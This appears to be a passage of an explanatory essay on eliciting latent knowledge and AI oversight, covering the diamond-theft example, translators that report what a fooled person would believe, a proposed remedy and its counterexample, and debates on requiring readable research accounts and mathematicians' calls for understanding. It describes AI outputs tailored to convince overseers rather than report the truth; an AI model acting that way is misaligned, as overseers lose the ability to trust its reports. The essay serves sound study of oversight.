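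A translator could learn to report what the system knows, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happened | Reports what the system knows | Reports what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in full view | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Stolen | Safe |

If the training examples come only from the first two rows, both translators get perfect scores. Adding examples from the third row makes things worse if the people labelling them are fooled, because training then penalises the translator that answers correctly.

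The danger is greater when the overseer lacks the AI's concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's. If the AI's model uses concepts that people don't have, a faithful translation may be complicated, and predicting what a person would believe may be easier to learn than translating.

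One proposed remedy was to reward translators whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a translator that imitates people should depend mostly on the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. An imitating translator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a lot with the internal state but still be based on what a person would believe.

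*unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects this problem with the chess study. Schut and colleagues found their concepts without human labels, so people's mistaken beliefs couldn't get in that way. But they also never had to work out which weights represented "the king is safe", because they could show grandmasters the moves. To use the same method on the diamond, researchers would have to identify the weights that represent theft, and they couldn't confirm their choice by looking at the picture.

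Christiano and colleagues show that training could produce the wrong translator. Researchers could test how often this happens by faking the picture in some cases without telling the people who supply the labels.

### Should AI researchers have to explain themselves?

A written explanation can fail as a translator can, by giving the overseer what they would find convincing. There are still good reasons to require AI researchers to write readable accounts of their work. An account gives critics something specific to attack, especially if agents write it before seeing any results, as they did in Anthropic's August study. A careful reader who keeps getting stuck on the same term also learns which concept they are missing.

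The main objection is that training for readable accounts may produce persuasive ones. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that jargon and length can sway readers even when the evidence stays the same. Elasky and colleagues argue that training a model to write solutions a weaker model can check rewards clear reasoning rather than true conclusions. People may also be poor critics of a system they have learned to trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system they knew was usually correct, and concludes that giving them meaningful help isn't easy.

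A strict requirement would also exclude some good ideas. Nobody could write a full account of the chess concepts the grandmasters learned, although the grandmasters called some of them "clever" and "very interesting". A laboratory could let agents explore such ideas but refuse to base a safety argument on them until somebody can explain them.

The chess study also suggests a better test of an account than asking readers whether they found it clear. Researchers could give one group of readers an agent's account and some examples, give another group only the examples, and ask both to predict how the agent's method will behave in new cases. A reader who guesses has about a one-in-5,000 chance of getting at least 18 of 20 yes-or-no predictions right. If the first group does much better than the second, its readers have learned something about the method from the account.

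Even this wouldn't show that the idea behind the method is correct. Astronomers understood Newton's law well enough to predict almost all of the movement of Mercury's perihelion, and the law was still wrong. But readers who can work out what an idea implies are much better able to notice when an experiment contradicts it.

### Mathematicians ask for understanding

Mathematicians already have results that they can verify before they understand them. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as only a proxy for understanding, which they consider the real goal of mathematics. One of them, Terence Tao, had discussed why the field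 needs to examine its goals and values at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The idea is older than the current models. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston: "What we are producing is human understanding." The Leiden Declaration, a response to AI that grew out of a workshop in September 2025, warns more broadly that AI may put the foundations of science under pressure unless people make deliberate choices and share responsibility (reported in Leiden University, 2026).

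The organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. The video tests whether at least one person can present the ideas, which a proof checker can't do. It is a fairly weak test, because someone can rehearse an explanation they don't understand, and viewers can't ask questions. Asking the author to apply the method to a new problem would reveal more.

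The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that people can come to understand an unfamiliar proof quickly. Researchers went from a proof that Impagliazzo found unreadable to an elementary one in about a month. But they had advantages that an alignment overseer may lack. The proof used existing mathematics, and a computer had already confirmed that it was correct, so they knew there was something to understand and could take their time. An overseer may have to understand an unfamiliar safety method before they can tell whether it works.
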